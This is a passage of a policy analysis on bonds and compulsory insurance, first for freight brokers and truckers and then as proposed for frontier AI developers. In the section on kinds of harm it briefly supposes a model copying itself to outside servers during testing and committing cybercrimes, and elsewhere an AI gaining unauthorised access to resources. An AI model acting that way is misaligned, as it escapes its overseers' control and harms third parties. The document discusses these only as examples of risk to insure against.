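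Greene, who worked for DAT, a company that runs online boards where brokers advertise loads, thought many of the brokers who lost their licences were "casual" ones that had never earned much from brokerage. DAT's brokers were mostly small, yet only a few had lost their licences, and its boards had a record number of loads for the season. SCDigest's *New Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Rules* (2013) likewise expected the active brokers to stay in business or become agents of larger firms. This evidence suggests that the bond mostly removed people for whom brokerage was a sideline, as one would expect of a flat fee, even though such brokers may pay every trucker on time.

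Truckers still had good reason to want a larger bond. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), whose members drive their own trucks, told FMCSA that $10,000 did not protect them from brokers who failed to pay. A study by the American Trucking Associations, the main trade group for trucking companies, found that the old bond had satisfied only 13 percent of truckers' claims against brokers. One trucker commenting in The Truckers Report recalled receiving $43 of more than $10,000 owed by a collapsed Florida broker. A $75,000 bond pays truckers more in such cases, whether or not it keeps bad brokers out of the industry.

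Price differences between brokers do not show that sureties can tell which brokers will pay truckers. Werner's premium rose from $77 to $338 a year and Cuthbertson's from $900 to $3,500. Werner argued that the companies facing high prices may be the ones truckers need protection from. But one surety quoted another broker $3,500 and then, after the broker shopped around, $1,300. The broker's finances had presumably not changed in between.

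Even the highest of these premiums would not deter a thief, since a broker that plans to collect $200,000 from shippers and disappear would gladly pay $3,500 first. The owner's personal guarantee deters only people with something to lose, so, as in construction, the surety has to refuse to bond the others. The Surety & Fidelity Association of America says that its members check applicants' finances and abilities. But in a comment on the coalition's request for an exemption, Melissa Carbonell, a broker since 2006, reported watching brokers run up bills with truckers, close, and start again with a new licence and another cheap bond, according to FMCSA's *Registration and Financial Security Requirements for Brokers of Property and Freight Forwarders* (2021).

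Another commenter argued that the larger bond could make fraud worse. The surety used to cancel the bond after about $5,000 to $7,500 of valid claims, the commenter said, but now waits until claims reach $35,000 or more, so a dishonest broker can keep working for longer. The commenter offered no records, but the mechanism is plausible because a surety has less reason to act on small claims against a large bond.

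In 2020 JW Surety Bonds, which sells these bonds, expected sureties to pay truckers $3.2 million to $3.5 million in claims that year. That is at most about $230 per broker if there were at least as many brokers as in 2014. The figure may be low because sureties choose brokers well, because most brokers pay truckers anyway, or because truckers don't bother to claim. To find out whether the bond screened out careless brokers, somebody would have to check whether those who lost their licences in December 2013 had drawn more claims on their old $10,000 bonds than brokers of the same size who stayed.

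### Brokers that call themselves dispatchers

A broker can also avoid the bond by claiming not to be a broker. According to the Small Business in Transportation Coalition's *Resubmission of Transportation Intermediary Bond Exemption Application* (2019), some former licence holders kept working as "dispatch services", arranging loads without a licence or bond. The coalition had asked FMCSA in 2018 to tighten its definition of a broker, and complained that the agency had never set up the enforcement programme it promised in 2013.

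The coalition wanted a five-year exemption for brokers with revenue under about $15 million, so that lawful small brokers would not have to compete with unbonded ones. Stephen Oatley, who opposed the exemption, agreed that many dispatchers were working as illegal brokers but thought removing the bond would do little to help. FMCSA refused the exemption in 2021. Neither side counted the dispatchers, so some of the brokers that left the register in 2013 may still have been arranging freight.

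The coalition also complained that FMCSA, when it raised the bond for household movers' brokers to $25,000 in 2010, had concluded that anything higher would harm competition. But David Gee, who heads a trucking industry group, said that by 2020 the price of a broker's bond had fallen to about $2,000 a year or less for an owner who gave a personal guarantee. David Owen, whose association represents small trucking companies, had feared that the bond would shut out small brokers, but said that it had not. Both men spoke for people the bond protects, but the growth in registered brokers is consistent with what they said.

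FMCSA tightened the rules on the security in 2023. It proposed the changes that January (FMCSA 2023), and firms have had to comply with the final version since 16 January 2026. The assets behind a trust fund must now be readily available, and loan and finance companies can no longer act as trustees. A surety or trustee must tell FMCSA when a broker becomes insolvent, and the agency can suspend a broker, or a provider of the security, in certain circumstances. These changes make it more likely that the $75,000 exists and that an insolvent broker stops trading. The amount still does not depend on a broker's record of paying truckers.

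### A warning from mortgage brokers

Many US states have required mortgage brokers, who arrange home loans, to post a bond or hold a minimum net worth. Kleiner and Todd's *Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter* (2007) reports that tighter requirements were associated with fewer brokers and more foreclosures. If the rules had removed careless brokers, one would expect fewer foreclosures.

A careful mortgage broker turns away people who cannot afford to repay, so it earns less than a careless one of the same size. A fixed cost could therefore drive the careful broker out of business first, as the single insurance price did to the careful solvent depot. But states may have tightened their rules because lending was already going badly, and foreclosures also depend on house prices and jobs. Because the finding is an association, it gives reason to doubt that a flat requirement protects customers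 but does not prove that it hurts them.

### Why Congress wanted truckers insured

The minimum for truck liability insurance protects people on the road. Congress set it in 1980, in the law that largely deregulated trucking, because it feared that new competitors would undercut safe companies by ignoring safety rules. According to FMCSA's *Examining the Appropriateness of the Current Financial Responsibility and Security Requirements* (2014), the House committee's report referred to a recommendation that the minimum be high enough to make insurers inspect trucking companies on site. The government did not have the staff to do so itself. Few financial assurance rules have aimed so explicitly to have private parties carry out inspections.

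Congress set minimum insurance at $750,000 for general freight and up to $5 million for hazardous cargo. The amounts took full effect in 1985 and have not changed since. FMCSA calculates that the $750,000 minimum would now be about $2.2 million if it had kept pace with core inflation, or $3.7 million if it had followed medical costs. The agency considered an increase in 2014, received almost 2,200 comments, and dropped the idea in 2017 because it lacked data. It told Congress in 2026 that it still didn't have the data it needed, partly because insurers keep their claims data private and many lawsuits end in confidential settlements.

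### Do small trucking companies crash more?

Nearly half of the interstate freight companies in FMCSA's records in 2013 had only one truck. A flat requirement burdens these companies most, so it matters whether they are more dangerous than larger ones. *A Firm Size and Safety Performance Profile of the U.S. Motor Carrier Industry* (Cantor, 2014) compared trucking companies by fleet size. An out-of-service violation is one serious enough for an inspector to take the driver or vehicle off the road.

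| Average for the group | One truck | More than 90 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Driver out-of-service violations per inspection | 0.086 | 0.031 |
| Vehicle out-of-service violations per inspection | 0.274 | 0.153 |
| Crashes per truck | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| FMCSA crash score (lower is better) | 2.38 | 0.10 |

The largest fleets had far fewer violations but more crashes per truck, and Cantor found that crashes per mile also tended to rise with fleet size. FMCSA's own crash score shows the opposite pattern for crashes. After Cantor adjusted for cargo and equipment ownership, larger carriers still had slightly fewer out-of-service violations, but fleet size had no detectable link with crashes per truck. Fleet size, cargo and equipment ownership together explained no more than 2 percent of the differences between carriers in violations and crashes. Removing small carriers at random would therefore be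 a very poor way to remove unsafe ones.

Small firms had a worse safety record in older data. Savage's *Empirical Research on Truck Safety* summarises his work with Leon Moses on the audits of 75,000 trucking firms, in which the largest firms had about half the crash rate of the smallest. Firms carrying their own goods crashed 20 percent less than those carrying other people's, perhaps because a crash would damage their own cargo.

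The OOIDA Foundation's *Analysis of the Volpe Report* (2014) reached the opposite conclusion about size. It found that eight very large carriers had 9.5 crashes a year per 100 trucks, against 5.56 for one-truck carriers. But the foundation chose the eight carriers itself, and it compared crashes per truck, not per mile. If the large carriers' trucks drove more than 1.7 times as far, the one-truck carriers had more crashes per mile.

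A trucking company's finances seem to affect safety partly through drivers' pay. *Compensation and crash incidence* (Ryley and Belzer, 2023) found that companies offering new drivers better benefits had fewer crashes. Higher pay per mile went with more crashes at some companies and fewer at others, depending on the existing pay level. Ryley and Belzer also note that the GAO linked safety to driver pay and carriers' economic health in 1991, though the Transportation Department rejected the finding. These associations suggest that a company short of money may well run more dangerous trucks. But a higher insurance premium leaves such a company with less to spend on drivers.

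Ryley and Belzer criticise the frozen $750,000 minimum because it leaves the public to pay for crashes, but two of their figures need care. They equate $750,000 with $273,662 in 2022 dollars, which reverses the conversion. The smaller figure is roughly what $750,000 in 2022 dollars would have been worth in 1985. They also say that truck and bus crashes cost $143 billion in 2018, about twice the industry's revenue. That comparison depends on a narrow measure of revenue, because FMCSA cites $642 billion for the whole industry in 2012.

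### What an insurer can see

An insurer can learn little about a small carrier from its crash record. At 5.56 crashes a year per 100 trucks, an average one-truck carrier has a crash about every 18 years. One twice as dangerous has a crash about every nine years, so about 70 percent of such carriers would still have a clean record after three years in business.

Inspections and audits are more informative. Moses and Savage found that the 2.5 percent of firms that did badly in both government audits and roadside inspections had an average crash rate twice that of the rest. The firms with the best records investigated their crashes and enforced the limits on drivers' hours. An insurer could check for these practices. Premiums vary with a firm's safety record, fleet size and type of work, so firms with the same minimum coverage can pay different prices.

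But no federal or state law requires insurers to review a carrier's safety record before they issue a policy, Rob Carpenter reports in the trade publication FreightWaves. He found that the riskiest 5 percent of carriers, ranked by their insurers' portfolios, accounted for 31.9 percent of crashes. That figure is hard to interpret without those carriers' share of the trucks or miles, since a group that includes big fleets will have many crashes however safely it drives.

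Carpenter's *Raising the trucking insurance minimum is overdue* (FreightWaves, 2026) describes a 2026 working paper that tests the idea more directly by linking insurance filings to the safety records of 314,078 carriers. The paper separates insurers that assess a carrier before covering it from those that don't, and treats captives and risk retention groups, two kinds of member-owned insurer, separately. A captive insures its owners, while a risk retention group is an insurer that similar businesses form to cover themselves, regulated mainly by one state (GAO, *Risk Retention Groups*, 2005).

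Carriers whose insurers assessed them had the best safety profiles, and those in risk retention groups had the worst. The pattern held within nearly every band of fleet size, which is closer to a proper test of screening than most evidence from other industries. Most likely, insurers that assess carriers refuse the bad ones or price them out. These insurers may also make the carriers they keep safer, or careful carriers may prefer them, and a comparison at one date cannot separate these effects.

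Even if insurers sort carriers in this way, that does not keep the worst ones off the road. A carrier that one insurer refuses can buy the same $750,000 of cover from a less careful insurer, and both policies satisfy the law. A licensing rule that accepts any insurer screens out only the operators that every insurer refuses.

Carpenter also has an interest in the result. He works mainly as an expert witness and as a consultant to captives, and his related ranking of insurers in FreightWaves' *Inside the Shadow Market* puts captives at the top. That ranking scores carriers on crashes, fatal crashes, out-of-service rates, violations and past loss of licence. His preferred reform is still sensible. It would require every insurer to read a carrier's federal safety record and document its assessment before issuing a policy. But an insurer could comply and still sell a policy to a carrier with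 a terrible record.

Government checks have improved safety without relying on insurers. Savage reports that the carriers the government singled out after audits cut their crash rates by 43 percent, and that the programme's benefits were more than four times its costs. Some of those firms might have improved anyway after a bad spell, but Congress had hoped insurers would change carriers' conduct in this way.

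### Would a higher minimum make insurers look?

A full assessment of a carrier costs $3,000 to $6,000, while a small carrier's premium may be only $8,000 to $15,000. FreightWaves' *How legislators and insurers built a trucking crisis* argues that insurers therefore skip the assessment, and that they would have too much at stake to skip it if minimum coverage were $2 million or $5 million.

But most carriers already buy more than the law requires. The owner-operators' association, OOIDA, says in *Minimum Financial Responsibility Requirements* that 98 percent of carriers subject to the $750,000 rule have at least $1 million of cover because the market demands it. The American Trucking Associations reported similar data from two of the ten largest truck insurers, with 6.5 percent of policies below $1 million and 83 percent at exactly $1 million. Raising the minimum to $1 million would therefore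 change little.

The same data allow a rough estimate of the effect of a $2 million minimum. About 0.73 percent of claims exceeded $1 million, and 0.31 percent exceeded $2 million. An insurer that raised its cover from $1 million to $2 million would therefore pay between $3,100 and $7,300 more on an average claim. That increase is noticeable, since the average crash costs about $18,000, but a $1 million policy already exposes the insurer to most of what it could lose on a bad carrier. The data are from 2013 or earlier, and large claims may be more common now. FMCSA cites a count of 265 jury awards above $1 million in trucking cases between 2012 and 2019, up from 79 between 2005 and 2011.

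*Financial Responsibility Requirements for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2013), a study by the Transportation Department's Volpe center for FMCSA, gave preliminary support to a higher insurance minimum. The OOIDA Foundation found passages in it that undercut the safety case, including an admission that insurers might not become more diligent. Volpe's researchers also thought that other ways of preventing crashes might work better and cost less.

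OOIDA says that higher premiums would drive experienced owner-operators out and leave the others with less to spend on brakes and tyres. It says its average member has driven more than 2 million miles without an accident, though members of a trade association may not be typical. It estimates that a 5 percent rise in premiums would cost the industry between $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion a year. In its brief, OOIDA says that damages exceed the current minimum in only 0.06 percent of crashes, but its foundation's paper implies 0.6 percent, ten times as many.

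Even 0.6 percent of crashes can account for a lot of money. The Trucking Alliance, a group of companies that wants a higher minimum, examined 8,692 settlements its members reached between 2005 and 2011. If every member had carried only $750,000 of insurance, 42 percent of the settlement money would have been above the limit. A higher minimum is therefore much easier to justify as a way to compensate badly injured people than as a way to keep dangerous carriers off the road.

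### Closing and reopening under another name

An owner with a bad record can close one trucking company and open another, known in the industry as a chameleon carrier. A flat minimum doesn't prevent this, because the new company buys the same $750,000 of coverage as any other newcomer. Pricing by record can even encourage the switch. If an insurer charges $20,000 a truck to a carrier with a history of violations and $11,000 to one with no history, the owner saves $9,000 a truck by switching, unless the insurer finds out who owns the new company.

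FreightWaves' *Insurers Judged By The Trucking “Company” They Keep* follows one carrier, White Hawk, whose principal had links to a company that closed in 2013. White Hawk bought cover from a risk retention group and other insurers of higher-risk carriers before moving to Great West, a stronger insurer. Great West judged White Hawk a poor fit only after insuring it, and decided not to renew the policy, but White Hawk was involved in a crash a week before the policy expired. FMCSA has since revoked White Hawk's authority to operate. One case doesn't show how common the practice is or how often insurers catch it.

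Reopening under a new name should help a broker less than a trucking company, because the broker's owner has personally promised to repay the surety, and that promise still holds after the old firm closes. But Carbonell describes brokers who reopened with another cheap bond, which suggests that some sureties did not check who they were dealing with, or that the owners had no assets to collect.

Renaming also distorts the evidence about which carriers leave the industry. A 2019 study by Guntuka and colleagues, which FMCSA cites, found that carriers with higher crash rates were more likely to exit. The insurance minimum had not changed for decades, so this finding describes ordinary turnover rather than screening. The exits may also include renamed carriers, if the study tracked companies instead of owners. Researchers could check by merging related firms, as Boomhower did in Texas. They would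 match closed carriers to new ones by owner, address and vehicle, then compare the crash rates of the matched new carriers with those of other new carriers of the same size.

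## Proposals to require insurance or other security from AI developers

Several lawyers and researchers want the law to require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to carry insurance, as trucking companies must. Under a licensing law, a developer would need a regulator's permission to train or release a model above some level of capability. The regulator would set conditions, such as passing safety tests, and could also require financial security, as coal mining regulators require a reclamation bond. A legislature could instead require security without licensing developers, and fine those that lack it.

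### What the law required in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes them as covering transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are a developer's plans for managing severe risks. None of these duties requires a developer to hold insurance, a bond or a minimum amount of capital. Unlike a capital minimum, which would burden poorly funded developers most, California's SB 53 (2025) places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

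The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires liability insurance from notified bodies, the outside organisations that check some high-risk systems before sale, but not from developers. In October 2020 the European Parliament had recommended that operators of high-risk AI systems be strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property, and carry insurance for those sums. The European Commission's 2022 draft directive on AI liability left compulsory insurance for a later review, and the Commission withdrew the draft in 2025.

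Congress has three main frontier AI proposals, none of which is law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July and since revised, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licence, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also introduce civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Targeted News Service reports that the bill's sponsors released the draft text on 2 December.

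Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three bills on 4 December and mentioned no insurance, bond or capital requirement in any of them. Their comparison is short and may have left out a minor clause. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could add such a requirement itself.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In October, a House Democrat also proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. More liability gives a developer a reason to buy insurance but, as with the solvent depots, only for losses it could pay without insurance. Losses too large for it to pay are the usual argument for making security compulsory.

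The proposals fall into five broad designs:

| Design | What the developer must do | Who examines the developer | Who bears losses above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | Buy a policy | The insurer | The developer, then victims |
| Three layers | Buy a policy and take part in an industry pool | The insurer, and whoever applies the federal eligibility rules | The federal government, as reinsurer |
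| Government insurance | Pay a fee for each large training run | Experts who answer a survey | Nobody, if the loss exceeds what a government can pay |
| Catastrophe bonds | Pay investors to put up a minimum sum | The compilers of a safety index | The developer, then victims |
| Shared liability | Pay part of what a failed rival owes | The other developers | Victims, once the other developers run out of money |

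### Insurance tied to liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made the best-known liability proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under current law, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains, a developer is generally liable only if it skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. A new technology has few such precautions. Weil would instead make developers pay for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness, and would require them to carry liability insurance, with a higher minimum for systems that could do more harm. Insurers would then have a reason to examine developers and charge them for risk.

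No policy could cover the worst disasters, though, so Weil would also let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that came from the same kind of failure. Suppose a shortcut in training carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 100 chance of a $20 million accident. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million, but no court will ever collect it. If the developer expects a court to add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the 1 in 100 chance of paying it adds the same $100 million to the expected cost of taking the shortcut.

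The insurance minimum would have to be very high for the threat of punitive damages to work, since a developer that cannot pay $10 billion will take a threat of that size less seriously. Some states, such as California and New York, would also have to change their laws to let insurers pay punitive damages.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that punitive damages of this kind would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also argues that courts may not find many smaller harms reliably linked to the catastrophic ones, and that their estimates of the link would vary widely from case to case. If the true chance of disaster in the example were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion, and a jury has no good way to tell that chance from the one assumed. Trout suspects that developers would respond to such an unpredictable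 threat by hiring better lawyers.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, argues in its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that liability grows automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know the cheapest ones. LawAI would let developers and their customers divide liability between them by contract, except for liability to people who have no contract with anyone involved.

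A legislature also has to decide which harms the insurance must cover. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who now works for an AI insurance start-up, recommends requiring only the few frontier developers to insure, and only against specified catastrophes, but for very large sums. They could not use a captive insurer that they alone own, and the insurer would need a high credit rating. Without those limits, a developer could meet the mandate with a promise from its own subsidiary, which would be worth little more than a coal company's self-bond.

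If developers had to carry insurance that no insurer would sell, frontier development would stop altogether, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory. To make cover available, he suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. Alternatively, governments could threaten to set up a joint underwriting association, which would require insurance companies to cover the risk jointly.

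### Private insurance, an industry pool and the government

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes dividing losses into layers. Every frontier developer would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring but non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme ones. Developers would have to meet eligibility criteria, which the government could change as the technology changed. Stetler proposes this instead of licensing, so the pressure on developers would come from the price and terms of insurance and the threat of losing eligibility.

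The scheme draws on US programmes for terrorism, floods, crops and medical malpractice, but its closest model is the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on the AI insurance market, insurers pay about the first $500 million of a loss under the Act, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government pays the rest. The government would therefore pay about $6.5 billion after a $20 billion accident and nothing after a $2 billion one.

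Under this arrangement, the industry pays most of the cost of a moderate accident, and each private insurer's losses are limited. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits it with giving insurers the confidence to enter the nuclear market, and reports that the government has made a modest profit from it. For AI, a similar backstop would guard against insurers suddenly withdrawing cover. The government could also run classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computer systems, and give insurers summary scores that no private evaluator could produce.

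Price-Anderson did much less to reward safety. Trout points out that the government charged nuclear operators indemnity fees at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully. Western Australia's levy on miners has the same weakness.

The political obstacles may be larger than the technical ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of the market, compares ways to cover losses that hit many policyholders at once. It finds that a government backstop could absorb the most losses but has the weakest short-term political prospects, because no AI disaster has yet forced the government and insurers to agree on one.

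### The government as insurer

Trout (2024) proposes replacing private insurers with a government programme. Any developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the run's effective compute, which is the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. In return, the government would cover the disasters that no private company can insure.

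The main difficulty is estimating the risk. Developers know the most about it, but they have an incentive to understate it because each wants a low fee. Trout would have an agency estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, then survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it is. To reward honest answers, the survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

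Each expert answers the question and predicts how everybody else will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40 percent of the experts put the chance of a disaster above 1 percent, but on average the experts expected only 25 percent to do so. Those who gave the higher estimate score the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.25, or about +0.47, and the others score the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.75, or about −0.22. People who sincerely hold a view have reason to think that others underestimate how common it is, so their true opinion has the best expected score. The method works only if respondents believe that most of the others are being honest.

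Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout would make independent experts the vast majority of respondents and exclude each developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Developers could then collude to lower everyone's fees, though each would be tempted to abandon the agreement to raise its rivals' costs. Trout would fine collusion heavily and pay whistleblowers modestly. However, the incentive to raise rivals' costs could push estimates too high.

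Trout wants part of the money to go to safety research. The government would top up developers' contributions using a formula called quadratic financing, which gives more to projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If three developers give $1 million each, the project receives $9 million, of which the government supplies $6 million. If a single developer gives the whole $3 million, the government adds nothing.

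Trout's sample survey question is about the likelihood of a disaster from a model trained on a certain amount of compute. If the fee were based on answers to such questions, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for training runs of the same size, which is the fault Trout finds in the nuclear fees. Separate estimates for each developer would avoid this, but the experts would then need to know how each company works. For disasters that would also destroy the government, the insurance would be worthless to victims, and the fee would act only as a tax on risk.

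### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI and suggests that regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount as a condition of a licence. The developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bonds and hold the investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors yearly interest. If a defined catastrophe happened, the money would pay for the damage and the investors would lose it.

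Interest on a bond like this has to far exceed the expected loss. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and adds four to six times that to compensate investors for uncertainty, so the bond would cost 10 to 14 percent of the sum covered each year. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could cover $350 million to $500 million in total. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators required the bonds.

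Each developer's rate would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices. If a better score lowered a developer's rate from 14 to 10 percent, it would save $4 million a year on $100 million of cover. AI Frontiers estimates that leading developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so that saving would give them little extra reason to be careful.

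The bond terms must also define what counts as a catastrophe and so triggers payment. A court judgment is an accurate trigger, but victims could wait years for one. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above some threshold, would release the money quickly, but only if the terms specified the right event. The bond could also pay out when losses across the whole industry pass a set figure, which avoids arguments over blame but makes careful developers share the cost of a careless one's accident. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that no trigger suited to AI exists yet, and that a badly chosen one may pay too little or nothing after a real loss.

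Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably also bring down the price of AI shares, so investors in AI catastrophe bonds would lose on their bonds and shares at once. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, and that a lack of buyers for the bonds would be a useful sign that the risk is larger than developers admit. But if developers had to issue these bonds to get a licence, a lack of buyers would shut out even careful developers.

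### Developers who pay for one another

Under most of these plans, a developer would put up money or pay a fee before anything goes wrong. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes collecting money afterwards. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other developers would have to pay the rest. US states run a similar scheme for insurance companies, in which the member companies cover the policies of one that fails.

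Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which Friedman would estimate from figures such as its compute, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion but can pay only $40 billion, and its three rivals have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The rivals would owe $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion of the remaining $60 billion.

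The scheme is meant to make rivals watch one another. A developer that might have to pay for another's mistake has a reason to share safety tools with it and to press for outside audits. Friedman expects developers to form mutual insurers to cover this new risk, as many large US law firms have done. Members that meet higher standards would get better coverage. He also suggests exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, so that competitors could cooperate without legal risk.

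Sharing losses might also make developers less careful, since others would pay. Friedman mainly answers that the others would pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, so it would lose as much as it would without sharing. He doubts that bankrupting a developer is always wise, though, because its staff and models might end up at a less scrupulous company. Alternatively, the others could start sharing the loss earlier and the developer could repay them over time.

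The proposed formula is a weaker part of the plan because compute, parameters and revenue measure a developer's size much better than its care. A careful developer could therefore lower its share only by shrinking. Friedman also accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely found developers liable.

### Insurers in place of hired auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditors would be independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check developers against safety goals. Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that lets a state agency approve up to five IVOs in a pilot, and a company certified by one would find it easier to defend itself in court. SB 813, a California bill to shield certified developers from lawsuits, failed.

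LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own independent verification organizations (IVOs), so a strict IVO might lose customers to a lenient one. LawAI would require liability insurance instead, so that the insurer assessing the risk loses money if its assessment is wrong.

An insurer has more at stake than an auditor who only collects a fee. But developers would choose and pay their insurers, just as they would their auditors, and a developer refused by a careful insurer could look for a laxer one, as truckers do. LawAI's case therefore depends on how much of a loss the insurer would bear itself, and on whether the law bars weak insurers, as Trout's narrow mandate would.

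Hadfield and Freedman argue in *Fortune* (2026) that independent checks by IVOs would make it possible to insure frontier AI. They compare IVOs to public companies' financial auditors. The comparison partly supports LawAI, since public companies also hire and pay their own auditors. But an insurer cannot price a developer's conduct without reliable information about it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies calls this lack of information the market's most fundamental failure in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers cannot see which models a customer runs, how it manages them, or whether the safeguards it describes exist.

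Cyber insurance is the closest test of these proposals so far, and the results are poor. CSIS says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would have let insurers control risk as well as price it. An article published by LawAI likewise finds that insurers' attempts to make customers more secure were largely ineffective. Audits of AI developers may arrive before insurance does. In early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

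### What insurers will sell

Mainstream insurers have been pulling back from covering AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". Berkley drafted an exclusion for several kinds of business policy that applies to claims over the development of AI as well as its use. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US industry, introduced optional wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. Policies without such wording may still pay for some AI losses because nobody thought to exclude them.

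Specialist firms have begun to fill this gap. An article by Trout for LawAI lists the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, along with Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. AIUC's founders include a former Anthropic employee. According to Upstarts Media, the company certifies businesses that meet a standard and then backs them if something goes wrong. At its launch in 2025, AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million. That is enough for many disputes between businesses, but one solar-panel installer, Wolf River Electric, is suing Google for $110 million over false search results.

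The largest developers can buy more insurance, but far less than the sums in the proposals. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the first layer of the nuclear scheme and about 0.2 percent of the $125 billion of damage that Friedman cites for Hurricane Katrina.

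*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise in their contracts to cover certain claims against customers. These promises depend on the developer's ability to pay, and they do not compensate people harmed by the model who are not customers.

Cover may grow, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers limits in the billions of dollars achievable by 2030. According to AI Frontiers, the market could not supply liability insurance for extreme catastrophes in early 2026, because insurers have no stable record of past losses to price from and one event could exceed the capital of any single insurer. A government that required high limits now would probably also have to create the insurer, through a mutual, a compulsory pool or its own budget.

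## Which of the five conditions would hold for AI developers

A financial requirement keeps out careless firms when five conditions hold: the careless firms are mostly the ones that could not pay, an insurer can tell how careful a firm is, the required sum is close to the cost of the likely harm, owners cannot escape the obligation, and the money remains available after the firm is gone. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is useful to test against these conditions because Trout favours compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers but doubts that their ability to pay is the main problem.

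The answers depend on the kind of harm. Trout calls an accident catastrophic if it is sudden and rare and costs more than $100 million. For example, a model might copy itself to outside servers during testing and commit several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Ordinary harms are smaller and more frequent, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice or a model reproducing copyrighted text. Customers can punish a developer for many ordinary harms by switching to another product, but people hurt in a catastrophe may never have been its customers.

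### Are the careless developers the ones that could not pay?

Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that any company can insure against by combining policies. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid. Smaller start-ups such as Cohere, Mistral and Imbue probably could not have. Most of what they own is software and reputation, and their staff could leave for a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to pay if their investors had put in more money after the disaster.

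Trout also thought Elon Musk's xAI better able to pay than most start-ups, partly because of Musk's personal fortune. That reason is doubtful, because shareholders do not owe their company's damages unless they have guaranteed them. If xAI owned its computer chips, worth about $4 billion in 2025, victims could claim those, but Musk could refuse to add any of his own money.

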